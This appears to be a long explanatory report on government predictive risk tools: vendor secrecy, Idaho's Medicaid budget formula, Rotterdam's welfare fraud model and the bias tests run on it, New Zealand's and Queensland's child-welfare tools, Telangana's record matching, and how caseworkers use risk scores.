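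False alarms also create more work when staff can't see what caused them. LeRúe told KPCC that if the law prevented the department from sharing records such as a parent's mental health history, it might show social workers only the score. A worker who knew that a score reflected drug treatment ten years ago could check whether the parent had recovered. A worker who saw only a score of 940 would have to investigate the whole family again to find out what had raised it.

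## What can anyone outside the vendor see?

What outsiders can check about a tool depends on which documents they have. The formulas for AURA and Rapid Safety Feedback were not public, but outsiders could judge AURA far better because its test results became public.

| If outsiders have | They can check |
|---|---|
| The list of variables | Whether the model uses sensitive or doubtful information, such as a person's native language |
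| The weights or the working model | How much one fact about a person raises the score |
| The code | How the software treats blank, late or mistyped entries |
| The training data | Whether the past cases resemble the people whom the agency now scores |
| The test results | How often flags are right and how many cases the tool misses |

Test results are the easiest of these to release, because a vendor can publish counts of right and wrong flags without revealing the model's weights. Training data is the hardest, because it consists of people's case files, which an agency would have to protect even if the vendor had no objection.

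Access also varies from person to person. An agency's analyst may have the formula while a caseworker sees only a score and the family doesn't know a score exists. A judge can order either side in a lawsuit to produce documents and can forbid anyone to share them, so a court can often see documents that reporters can't.

Outsiders may be unable to get documents about a tool for several reasons. The vendor may claim a trade secret, meaning information that its owner keeps secret and that has commercial value because competitors don't have it. The contract may also bar the agency from disclosing the model, or may leave the only copy with the vendor. Or the agency may never have asked for the documents. Public records laws generally cover what an agency already holds, so a request won't produce results from a test that nobody ran.

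### What records requests turned up

In a study published in 2018, law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman used public records requests to find out what 42 agencies in 23 states could supply about six algorithmic programs. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) reports that only Allegheny County provided its algorithm, with every factor and weight, and a substantial account of how its developers built it. In most cases the agencies' documents showed that they had no access to the algorithm or its design. Most also had no record of what problem the program was supposed to solve or how they would measure success.

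Agencies have less excuse for the missing statements of purpose than for the missing formulas. An agency may lack the weights because the vendor treats them as a trade secret, but it can still write down what it wants the tool to do.

A count as low as one in 42 can reflect legal exemptions and missing files as well as vendors' objections over trade secrecy. When the researchers asked 16 courts about a tool for assessing defendants, only one gave any information, and most claimed that they were exempt from such requests.

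In *Illinois Department of Children and Family Services Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback*, Morisy (2016) asked the department for Rapid Safety Feedback's source code and training data, the department's correspondence with Eckerd and Mindshare, any validation studies, and the five most recent sets of inputs and outputs. The department sent a response letter and two redacted contracts, each for a different fiscal year. It may have had a validation study and withheld it, but none of the released files has a name that suggests it is one. The request appears to be part of Brauneis and Goodman's study, so it should not count as separate evidence.

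A later request in Florida, *Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback aggregate data* (Feathers, 2021), names Eckerd's product in its title but asked about a child welfare model that the state had developed under a contract with the consulting firm EY. The department released a record in answer to a question about how the model calculated scores, but it had none showing how many children of each race, gender or disability status received each level of risk, because "the pilot was never connected to child participant characteristics." Even with the complete formula, an outsider could not have used the department's records to check whether Black children scored higher than white children.

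*Outsourced & Automated* (Fergusson, 2023), a report from the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), draws on more than two years of research. EPIC collected state contracts through records requests and public contracting databases, and interviewed procurement experts, officials and legal aid organizations. The report lists the contracts in a 57-page table. Fergusson concluded that vendors routinely use trade secret law and contract terms to keep information private, even when disclosure could reduce harm.

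EPIC wanted to illustrate national trends and didn't try to find every contract, so its collection can't show what share of agencies accept such terms. EPIC also defines AI systems broadly enough to include eligibility software, so many of the listed products may make no predictions.

Some of Fergusson's examples show that a contract reveals little about the data behind a score. Thomson Reuters offers Fraud Detect to 42 states, the District of Columbia and Guam. The product draws on credit agencies, location services, social media and other companies' databases. A claimant who obtained the state's contract would still not know which commercial record had raised suspicion, or whether that record was correct.

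Keeping a system from the public does not make it secure. Deloitte's unemployment insurance software, uFACTS, uses proprietary code and data tables, but in Ohio a woman fired by one of Deloitte's subcontractors could still open people's applications and remove fraud flags.

### Buying a system as making policy

Mulligan and Bamberger argue that an agency makes policy when it buys a machine-learning system, whether or not it means to. Someone has to decide what outcome the model will predict, which past cases it will learn from, how to weigh a false alarm against a missed case, and how far staff may depart from the result. These are choices about how the government treats people. If officials made them openly as policy, administrative law would require expertise, stated reasons and some public involvement.

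Purchasing law is meant to secure benefits such as a good price and fair competition among bidders. Usually only a losing bidder can challenge the decision. The process has no place for a parent who objects to the threshold in a child welfare model or a researcher who thinks the target outcome is wrong. When the agency leaves these choices to a vendor, Mulligan and Bamberger say, there is "no public participation, no reasoned deliberation, and no factual record."

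Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Wisconsin judges used it when sentencing defendants. A defendant named Loomis challenged the tool, partly over its use of gender. The case went through the state's highest court, and in 2017 the federal government told the US Supreme Court that it was still "unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender." Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin had considered the question when it acquired the tool.

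They propose holding important design choices to the rule that an agency's actions must not be "arbitrary and capricious". This would require the agency to get expert advice and justify its decisions. They also recommend public impact assessments and "contestable design", which means software that exposes the values built into it and lets people challenge them.

Such a process would take time, and an agency that retrains its model every year could hardly hold hearings each time a weight changed. Mulligan and Bamberger would therefore reserve it for choices that limit the agency's future discretion or settle questions of value. Those would probably include the threshold in a hotline model but not the choice between two similar ways of filling in a missing birth date.

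The argument is right about who gets a say, but it blames purchasing too much. An agency that writes its own software can make the same choices without telling anyone.

### Idaho's formula

Idaho's Medicaid program pays for services that let adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community. In 2011 the state's Department of Health and Welfare cut many of their annual budgets. The department called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets" and refused to disclose its formula, according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The plaintiffs argued that federal Medicaid law requires a state to keep its method of setting budgets "open to public inspection", Courthouse News reported.

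The department had built the formula itself, so it was claiming its own rules for dividing public money as a trade secret. A federal court stopped the cuts and ordered disclosure, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2015. ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans with Developmental Disabilities* says the injunction restored about $30 million a year for a class of about 4,000 people. That averages $7,500 a year per person, although the state had not cut everyone's budget.

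An assessor visited the participant, filled in a form of about six pages and typed the answers into a computer. The software used a simple formula that started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one woman it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation. That brought the total to $30,167.94, which her other answers then changed.

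Unlike a risk model, this allocation formula calculates a sum of money and flags nobody, so precision and sensitivity don't apply to it. But the department fitted it to past records, as developers do with a predictive risk model, and those records were of very poor quality.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) reports that the department started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. In another 643, the Medicaid number matched nothing in the state's systems. Other records were incomplete or absurd, including one that gave a participant a budget of $24 million. Staff loaded 998 records into their statistical software, which could use only 733. Nobody at the department found out why at the time, but a later analysis showed that the others lacked crucial answers from the assessments.

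The court said the department lost 66 percent of the original sample, but only 733 of the 3,512 records were left, a loss of 79 percent. The court's figure is roughly right if the count starts after staff had thrown out the first 1,300 records.

The department answered that the remaining sample of 733 was large enough to be statistically significant. A sample of that size can be large enough if the missing records resemble those that remain, but in Idaho they did not. The region around Caldwell had far fewer records than its size called for, apparently because of a change in how its staff kept the database. A larger sample with the same gap would have been skewed in the same way.

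The department estimated that the formula gave too little money to 10 to 15 percent of the program's participants, or 360 to 540 of about 3,600 people. It pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but this did not help people whose needs were far above average. When staff still reviewed budgets on request, they raised 62 percent of those they reconsidered. People with inadequate budgets were presumably the most likely to request a review, so the formula was not necessarily wrong for 62 percent of all participants.

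The department knew it needed to recalculate the formula every year but had not done so. It had never checked how many people received too little. A program manager testified that the department had always meant to test the formula, but that lawyers had advised it to stop any testing or improvement during the lawsuit.

Publishing the formula alone would not have revealed most of this. The sum of $24,476.75 looks just as precise whether it comes from good records or bad ones. The plaintiffs learned about the discarded files because their lawyers could obtain internal documents and question the department's analyst under oath.

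The case did involve a private company's secret, a booklet from the publisher Houghton Mifflin Harcourt that assessors used to score what a person could do, such as copy a circle or ask for food at the table. Assessors transferred the scores to worksheets by hand and added them up, and a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the booklet but could not copy it or use it at an appeal hearing. The publisher said that copying would reduce its sales and that people who knew the questions might prepare their answers.

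To decide whether the ban was fair, the court weighed the importance of the benefits, the risk of mistakes and the burden of better safeguards. It found that the ban violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes something away, because nobody could prove an addition mistake without showing the page it was on. Releasing only the necessary pages and forbidding people to circulate them could address the publisher's concerns.

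The court also held that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily. It ordered the department to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a better tool and on regular testing. It required written standards for appeals and a competent helper for each person who appealed, since almost 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator.

The same conflict arose again when Idaho considered the Supports Intensity Scale, an assessment that 20 states and the District of Columbia used. Its publisher did not allow Medicaid recipients to see the manual, and the state asked the court to approve that restriction. In September 2023 a magistrate judge refused and, according to the ACLU of Idaho, wrote that keeping the manual from people even during appeals "defies logic". Idaho could release the manual or choose another assessment.

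### Rotterdam's fraud model

Journalists have examined in unusual detail a risk model that Rotterdam, in the Netherlands, used from 2017 to 2021 to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version. Each year, officials ranked recipients by risk and investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. An investigation could end with a cut in benefits or a demand for repayment, but the model only selected people to investigate. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) incorrectly states that the city used the model to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people.

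Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) explains that the newsroom took almost two years to get the model. Reporters filed more than 100 requests in a dozen countries. Authorities usually refused, saying disclosure would help fraudsters or expose a company's technology. Of the dozens of cities the reporters approached, only Rotterdam shared its code. The city handed over the working model later, when it faced possible court action.

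Rotterdam refused to release the training data for privacy reasons. It sent charts of each variable instead, and the reporters found real records, without names or addresses, in the code behind the charts. The city confirmed that it had included the records by mistake. Lighthouse Reports decided to keep them for its analysis and delete them after publication.

The model used 315 variables and 500 decision trees. Each tree applied up to nine yes-or-no tests to the facts about a person, and the software combined the 500 results into a score between 0 and 1. Because the result of one test determined which test came next, the same fact could raise one person's score and lower another's.

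Some of the variables were doubtful. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a joint article by Lighthouse and WIRED, reports that 54 of the 315 variables came from caseworkers' impressions, including comments on people's appearance. The software reduced comments to a one or a zero. A comment that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" became a one, as would have praise for the person's ambition. The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that the model used their notes.

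About 20 variables concerned language. One gave each language a number. Half of the people in the data had a zero, and the city could not say what the zero meant.

The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had investigated, and about half of them had broken the rules. When the city chose people at random, it found violations in only about 21 percent. The rates differed because investigators had also followed anonymous tips and checked whole groups, such as men in a particular area. A model trained on such cases may flag the kinds of people officials used to suspect.

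The data set included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set of that size would have included about 880. Age still influenced the score more than any other variable, and being young raised the score. The label "fraud" was also misleading, because it covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating.

According to the city's own evaluation, the model was 50 percent more accurate than picking people at random. Suppose this means its selections were right one and a half times as often, and that random checks would find violations in 21 percent of cases. Then 1,000 investigations would uncover about 315 violations instead of 210. The other 685 people would have been investigated, perhaps with officials counting the toothbrushes in their bathrooms, although they had done nothing wrong.

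Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called this "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, since identifying 105 additional violations is of some use to a city. But a perfect model would have done almost five times as well as chance, so this one, with its 315 variables, achieved very little.

### How the reporters tested for bias

Lighthouse tested the model in two ways. It first compared how often it flagged people in different groups, such as men and women. Equal rates would satisfy what statisticians call statistical parity:

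P(flagged | woman) = P(flagged | man)

The women in the data might be younger than the men, so unequal flagging rates alone don't show that gender made the difference. To isolate the effect of gender, the reporters made two copies of the data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and ran both through the model. Any difference in the results had to come from the gender variable. People were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged when listed as women.

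The results for parenthood show why both tests are useful. Parents made up 1.7 times as large a share of the flagged group as of the whole data. When the reporters changed every record to that of a parent with one child, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other things that parents had in common, such as a past relationship.

The effect of language was much larger. With everything else equal, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination by origin.

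These tests could not show whether the model was wrong more often about some groups than others, because Rotterdam would not tell the reporters which people in the data had actually broken the rules. The reporters also ran the tests on the training data, which did not represent the city's welfare population well because its scores were high and it was missing young people. A second run on artificial data gave mostly similar results.

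### Whose model was it?

The reporters tested the version of Rotterdam's model from 2020 and 2021, when the city had the code, the records and its own data scientists. The city had taken over development from Accenture in 2018 and retrained the model every year. About 70 percent of the variables were the same as in the 2017–18 model, so some of the original design had probably survived, but the city was not dealing with a vendor's black box.

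Rotterdam also had reason to worry that its model flagged certain groups too often. Staff never ran the test for this that was included in the model's code, but they ran similar tests, found such imbalances and changed the variables four times. In 2021, a member of the city's government insisted that there was no bias in the algorithm's input or output. The city suspended the model later that year, after its own tests and a critical outside review.

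Rotterdam had already stopped using the model by 2023, although *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, dates its end to that year and credits the journalists. The reporting did have an effect. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Suspicion Machines*, the city afterwards gave up its plans for a replacement.

Van Schie and colleagues also argue that the city could have found the biases before it used the model, by examining the model's categories against the history of Dutch welfare. The variables partly support this. Critics could see that a fraud model shouldn't treat a caseworker's praise as a warning sign without inspecting its 500 decision trees. A list of variables can't show how accurate a model is, but it would have given critics many questions to ask in 2017.

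### The case for secrecy

Vendors have a fair claim to protect work they paid for. The claim is strongest when the document is the product, as with the assessment booklet in Idaho, because anyone could copy it. It is weaker for a set of weights fitted to one county's records, because a competitor would have to refit them for the next county and might learn more from the code that cleans and links the files.

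The fear that people will game a tool is also reasonable. Caseworkers in the Midwest agency adjusted children's mental health scores to get foster parents more money. A welfare recipient who learns that having a roommate raises suspicion may stop mentioning theirs.

People can't change their age, so publishing the weight a model gives it doesn't help them manipulate their scores. Some other variables are so easy to manipulate that an agency should ask why it uses them. Rotterdam's model, for example, counted how often someone had emailed the city. A welfare recipient who knew this might email less often, although the law requires recipients to report changes promptly.

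Neither argument justifies hiding everything from everyone. A court or an independent tester can examine a model under a duty of confidentiality, and nobody can game a tool just by knowing how often its flags are right. An agency can also check some sales claims without seeing any code. Lighthouse found that consulting firms estimated welfare fraud at close to 5 percent of benefit spending, while some national audit offices estimated it at 0.2 to 0.4 percent. A buyer who believes the higher figure will expect at least 12 times as much fraud as the auditors found.

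### Does secrecy make tools worse?

The Idaho and Rotterdam cases suggest that a tool can perform badly even when no vendor withholds anything from the agency. Idaho wrote its own formula using flawed records. Rotterdam had an evaluation of its model and kept using the model. Access to a model is also of little use if nobody examines it. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias, according to a Lighthouse Reports article about Amsterdam's later attempt to build a fairer model.

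Secrecy delayed the discovery of problems with these tools. Nearly five years passed between Idaho's budget cuts and the ruling on the formula's reliability, although an injunction protected participants for much of that time. In Rotterdam, officials used the model to investigate people for four years before suspending it, and the public could not see how it worked until 2023.

In Idaho, secrecy probably also made some individual results worse. If participants had been able to bring the scoring pages to a hearing, they could have had addition errors corrected, along with the budgets based on them. This would not have improved the formula, but those participants would have received the right amount of money.

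It is harder to say whether vendors build worse models when they expect nobody to inspect them. They plausibly do, because testing costs money and a bad result can lose a sale. But the tools that outsiders have examined are unrepresentative, because people seldom go to much trouble to examine a tool that seems to work. Idaho's formula came to light through a class action, and Rotterdam's model through a two-year campaign for records.

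## What goes wrong when a tool does not fit the local population and culture?

Yan and colleagues also claim that vendors' algorithms often fail to account for the cultural setting of the data and of the decisions people make with them. This covers several problems. Official records may reflect whom the authorities watch, and what they count as neglect, as much as how parents treat their children. An agency may use a tool fitted to people somewhere else. Local staff may ignore a score or read it in a way the tool's designer never expected.

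### Who gets into the records

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 children in each of two neighborhoods suffer neglect. In the first, many families receive benefits and often meet officials, and investigators confirm 30 of the 50 cases. In the second, families use private doctors and schools, and investigators confirm 15. If a model is trained on confirmed cases and can tell the neighborhoods apart, for instance from benefit records, it will rate children in the first as twice as likely to suffer neglect. It will also pass a local validation, because that validation relies on the same confirmed cases.

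Real databases can leave out part of the local population. Before Allegheny County launched its model, Erin Dalton told The Chronicle of Social Change that the county had data from only about half of its school districts. The county had first approached the districts that served many of its existing clients, "which means that affluent students get left out."

An agency's findings can also leave out children it already knows about. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) calculated that most children in California with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. Until someone investigates, the records show no maltreatment, so a model fitted to them uses the child as an example of a safe child.

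### New Zealand's model and Māori families

A few years before Allegheny launched its tool, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development commissioned a model from a University of Auckland team led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who later led the Allegheny project. Allegheny's tool scores children after someone calls a hotline. The New Zealand model would have scored children nobody had reported, using records such as their parents' benefit histories.

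The first version covered children whose families had received benefits before the child turned two. *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment* (Dare 2013), an ethical review for the ministry, reports that these were about a third of all children but 83 percent of those with confirmed maltreatment by age five. Their rate of confirmed maltreatment was about ten times that of other children. Poverty strains families, but families on benefits also deal with officials more often, and these figures can't show how much each contributes to the difference.

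Dare judged the model ethically justified if the ministry followed 17 recommendations. These included leaving families free to refuse help and teaching staff to guard against confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only what supports an existing belief. Dare did not assess the technical case for the model's accuracy.

The ministry also commissioned a review of what the model would mean for Māori, New Zealand's Indigenous people. Vaithianathan and Dare were among its six authors, so it was not fully independent. The review, *Ethical Issues for Māori in Predictive Risk Modelling* (Blank, Cram and colleagues, 2013), reported results for a fuller version of the model that could cover 94 percent of newborns. Māori made up 69 percent of the 3,000 children with the highest scores, compared with 61 percent of children with confirmed maltreatment by age two.

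If the two shares had matched, the list would have included about 240 fewer Māori children. The gap doesn't prove that the model overestimated their risk, because a group with a higher recorded rate will often make up a larger share of the highest scores than of all cases, even when every probability is correct.

The ministry concluded that a separate model for Māori could correct the imbalance. But such a model would still be trained on confirmed findings, so it could bring 69 percent down to 61 without establishing whether 61 percent was a fair measure of harm.

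Blank and colleagues started from the view that targeting could benefit Māori, because more help would go to groups with more children at high risk. That benefit depended on services that worked for Māori families. About 2,000 Māori newborns a year would be in the high-risk group, and serving them would occupy the entire Māori workforce available for preventive services, leaving nobody for other Māori newborns.

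The review also warned of "hyper-vigilance". Families with high scores would have more contact with social workers, who might then find more maltreatment. This would help a child in danger, but about 70 percent of the children in the high-risk group would have no confirmed maltreatment by age five. Any extra findings would also enter the records, which could be used to train a later version of the model.

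Another concern was that child welfare programs often record structural problems as "parental deficits". The review cited an American program that offers housing vouchers to families at risk of losing their children. Its developers estimated that inadequate housing led to up to a third of placements. If officials record a damp, crowded home as neglect, a model trained on those records will predict bad housing under the label of maltreatment.

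### Why the minister stopped the trial

The ministry planned a two-year observational study in which it would score newborns and see which came to harm. In November 2014, officials described the plan to Anne Tolley, the new minister for social development. *Governing by Algorithm?* (Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, 2021), a teaching case based partly on interviews with Tolley, reports that she thought officials meant to withhold help from high-risk children. Tolley wrote "not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats" on the paper, ordered the work to stop and arranged for the annotated document's release.

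Officials had not proposed to withhold services, and Dare replied that the children would have received the same ones with or without the study. Even so, the ministry would have had a list of newborns at high risk and taken no extra action for two years, which many people would find hard to accept. A test on old records avoids this problem, and the Auckland team had already done one.

Tolley later explained that, in the minister's view, officials and academics had developed the model without understanding people's everyday lives. Tolley asked what a social worker was supposed to say at the door of a family that had done nothing wrong. These concerns had little to do with accuracy. Tolley also said that Māori and Pākehā (New Zealanders of European descent) saw a child as part of a wider group, and that solutions usually came from the community.

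The ministry had presented its work to expert groups and a Māori Reference Group over two years, according to *Predictive modelling*, an official summary. Brendan Boyle, who ran the ministry, thought in hindsight that the plan had also needed a clear path to public consultation. Blank and colleagues had recommended wide consultation with Māori, but only after the ministry had a firm proposal. Waiting made the discussion more concrete, but it also meant most people heard about the model through a scandal.

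The trial never took place, so nobody knows whether the scores would have led social workers to treat Māori families unfairly. The episode is better evidence that an agency can lose public permission for a tool before learning whether the tool works.

### The Māori data-rights response

Some Māori critics want more than consultation. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, campaigns for Māori rights over data about Māori. Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that data should be subject to the laws of the nation it comes from, which can be a tribe or a state.

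New Zealand's Privacy Act protects individuals but has no provisions for the rights of groups, according to Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Mana Raraunga*. In *Māori Perspectives on Trust and Automated Decision-Making*, West, Wilson and colleagues (2020) illustrate this gap with a program that tests wastewater for illegal drugs. The results identify no individual, but they can still bring suspicion and surveillance to a whole community. A risk model can do the same if it gives many families in one group high scores.

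Te Mana Raraunga therefore proposed replacing "social licence", which depends on individuals' trust, with "cultural licence", which depends on the collective trust of Māori and their iwi (tribes). It also called the government's voluntary algorithm charter too weak and asked for regulation with ways to hold agencies to account. More recently, RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* reported that iwi leaders had drawn up their own safeguards.

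According to West and colleagues, Cindy Blackstock, a First Nations advocate from Canada, used her peer review of the Māori ethical report to propose that the ministry develop the model and the services together, and separate neglect caused by poverty from other harm. The developers had tried separate models for neglect and each type of abuse, but found no significant difference in how well they predicted. That test did not address Blackstock's concern, because a family without adequate housing and a family with a violent parent may have equal scores but need different help.

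Removing ethnicity from a model may not solve the problem either. New Zealand's prison service uses a score called RoC\*RoI to predict reconviction. The first version added points for being Māori. In 2004 the service reduced that weight to zero and adjusted the other variables, and the score remained as accurate. West and colleagues argue that the other variables had become proxies for ethnicity, much as Rotterdam's language variables could stand in for a person's origin.

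That plausibly explains a gap between the average scores of Māori and other offenders. It does not explain another result that West and colleagues cite, in which Māori offenders scored higher when every other entry was identical. If ethnicity had a weight of zero, those scores should have been equal. Someone needed to check whether the test used the new version and whether the other entries matched.

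### An imported checklist in Queensland

The Australian state of Queensland used Structured Decision Making, the American actuarial checklist, for many years. No machine learning was involved.

In August 2022 Queensland's child protection department stopped using three parts of its screening tool: the family risk evaluation, the re-evaluation and the assessment of whether a child could return home. *Queensland child safety department ditches 'racially biased' screening tool* (2022) reports that the decision followed research by Brian Jenkins and Clare Tilbury. Using the department's own data, they found the racial bias that experts had suspected. Jenkins said such tools tended to have high false positive rates for Indigenous children. The report gives no error rates, so readers can't tell how large the difference was.

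A checklist can produce this result even if race is not one of its items. Suppose that none of 1,000 Indigenous families and 1,000 other families will have any further trouble, but investigators have visited 400 of the Indigenous families and 200 of the others before. If an earlier investigation is enough for a high-risk rating, the false positive rate will be 40 percent for Indigenous families and 20 percent for the others.

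The developers had said that their tools worked equally well for different racial groups. According to Jenkins, they based this on comparisons of Black and white children in the United States. Those comparisons provide little evidence of how well the tools work for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander families, who have a different history with a different child protection system.

A tool's questions may also fit the local culture badly. The Australian Centre for Child Protection's *Child protection risk assessment and Australian First Nations families* argues that assessments built on Western ideas of child development often fail to capture Aboriginal ways of raising children. If a child regularly sleeps at a grandmother's or an aunt's house, a form that expects one or two caregivers at a single address might record this as instability, even if several reliable adults care for the child.

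Queensland's checklist also shows how a tool can get worse over time. Its developers occasionally updated it using what had happened to similar families. Jenkins described a "ratchet effect": the more often the department intervened with one kind of family, the more likely the tool became to recommend intervening with other families of that kind.

The department deserves credit for giving researchers its data and acting on preliminary results. But it abandoned only part of the system. *Structured decision making*, Queensland Child Safety's official policy, still directs staff to use other parts, including a safety assessment and an assessment of the child's strengths and needs. Jenkins wanted agencies to ask what a family needs instead of how likely it is to return to their attention, and keeping these assessments goes some way toward that.

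Dropping a checklist could not by itself undo the pattern in its data. The Queensland Family and Child Commission's *Principle Focus* (2026) reports that First Nations children are half of all children in out-of-home care in the state. That doesn't show that the decision to drop the checklist failed, because many other things affect who enters and leaves care.

### Matching names in Telangana

A tool can also fit badly in the place where officials developed it. The southern Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to check who qualifies for subsidized food. Software from the company Posidex compares names, addresses and other details across government databases to estimate which records belong to the same person or household. Officials can then apply rules, such as one that excludes car owners.

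Al Jazeera's *How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (2024) describes Bismillah Bee, whose family lost its food card after the system apparently confused her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. Such mistakes are likely wherever many people share a few names and clerks spell them differently.

The state canceled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019. After India's Supreme Court ordered new checks in 2022, officials reviewed 205,734 applications from people who had lost their cards and found 15,471 (7.5 percent) eligible. That percentage is not the software's error rate, because not everyone who lost a card applied for a review and some cancellations had causes other than a false match.

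Samagra Vedika is predictive only in a loose sense. It estimates a present fact, whether two records describe the same person, and then applies eligibility rules. Unlike a parent with a high risk score, Bee could in principle prove the system wrong, because whether her husband owned a car could be checked. But she had to go from office to office, and her case reached the Supreme Court.

### What staff do with a score

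Even a well-fitted tool affects families only through the people who use it. Christin's *Algorithms in practice*, the other work that Yan and colleagues cite on this point, found a gap, which Christin calls "decoupling", between what managers expected of risk scores in criminal courts and what court staff did with them. Staff delayed using the scores, manipulated them or openly criticized them. Web journalists did much the same with software that measured their articles' popularity.

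For a more recent study, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which child welfare teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment and made decisions about them. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see a risk score and others not to.

Douglas County built its model with a center at Auckland University of Technology. The developers fitted it to records from the Denver area and left out Douglas County's own. This kept the county's cases free for a fair test, but meant that the weights reflected other places. The model used 460 variables to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years, and gave each child a score from 1 to 20.

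Teams read the family's history and the new report and discussed whether to investigate before they looked at the score. If the score was very high or very low and matched their view, they took it as confirmation and moved on. They mostly ignored scores in the middle. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and didn't know what it meant.

The screen also showed how often children with each score were later removed, which would have helped staff interpret the scores. A child with a score of 20 had a 35 percent chance of removal, while a child with a score below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance. The staff looked at the number on the dial, and nobody discussed the percentages.

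When a score contradicted their judgment, workers usually explained it away. They said the model gave too much weight to the past, or to a factor such as alcohol, and ignored the family's present circumstances. Some of this criticism was sound. The model did not use the new report, so its score could not reflect that a child had just been injured. The score also could not reflect that a parent had recently stopped taking medication, or that a family already had a counselor.

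Other criticisms were based on misunderstandings. Workers were right that the tool lacked context, but they often did not know what information it left out. For example, they expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the model did not use criminal records. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the materials.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision, and in both a high score led the team to act on a report it had meant to dismiss. They found no statistically significant link between scores and decisions, but with so few reports the margin of error is wide. If one child scored ten points higher than another, the odds of an investigation could have been anywhere from about 60 percent lower to 80 percent higher.

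In the county's larger randomized trial, which is a better guide to the overall effect, teams with scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. The recorded teams may also have behaved differently because they knew researchers were recording them, and the recordings date from soon after the tool was introduced.

Scores can have a larger effect elsewhere. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors saw a score alongside the case records. For children at the highest predicted risk, access to the score increased services and foster care placements and reduced later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

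When staff saw the score may partly explain the difference. In Douglas County, a team saw it after reaching a view, and changing that view meant admitting doubt in front of colleagues. In Northampton County, supervisors had the score from the start, along with other information. The counties also used their scores at different stages of a case, so this explanation needs a direct test.

Decisions also vary with workers' experience. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child abuse hotline, found that senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to send a case for investigation, even at the same risk score. A family's treatment can therefore depend on which worker takes the call, however accurate the model is.

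The models researchers have built also tend to leave out the context that workers said was missing. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare*, examined 50 publications. Thirty used a child's traumatic experiences as predictors, but only 11 used the child's strengths, and only two used characteristics of the agency. Most left out caseworkers' notes, where a worker might have written that a grandmother had moved in to help.

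### How much can local refitting correct?

Church and Fairchild, whom Yan and colleagues cite for the claim about culture, argue that prediction can help professionals make decisions more accurately, objectively and quickly. But in their title, *In Search of a Silver Bullet*, they mock the hope that a model will fix the system by itself. They worry that some methods may lead to discriminatory practices or harmful consequences for vulnerable children and families. An agency therefore has to consider how a model would work within its programs, and whether using it would be ethical, before deciding what role to give it.

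Much of this may be correctable. An agency can first validate the imported model on local data. If the model ranks families well but overstates their risk, an analyst can rescale the probabilities. If the ranking is poor, the analyst can estimate new weights from local records and then compare the errors for each group. The result need not be discriminatory. Rittenhouse (2026) found that Allegheny's tool reduced disparities between Black and white children.

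Testing a tool on the local population before staff begin using it is a good way to address the problem of a tool fitted somewhere else. Queensland might have learned about its checklist's errors years earlier if someone had first tested it on Indigenous families.

A tool is harder to test in a small community. Suppose an agency has records on 400 Indigenous families, of whom 40 had the outcome, and the tool flagged 28 of those 40. Its sensitivity appears to be 70 percent, but with so few cases the true figure could easily be from 56 to 84 percent. The agency could combine several years of records or work with neighboring agencies, but either choice might bring back the differences in time or place it was trying to avoid.

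Refitting a tool cannot correct records that reflect who is watched. In the example of the two neighborhoods, new weights based on the same confirmed cases would again make one look twice as dangerous as the other. Jenkins warned that frequent refitting could make the problem worse if each round of investigations supplies the data for the next.

An agency would need different evidence to find the error. It could compare scores with hospital injuries, as Allegheny did, although hospital records also miss some children. It could also ask community members to review how investigators distinguish neglect from poverty or an unfamiliar way of raising children. If the definition of neglect is wrong, a model that predicts it more accurately will repeat the mistake more consistently.

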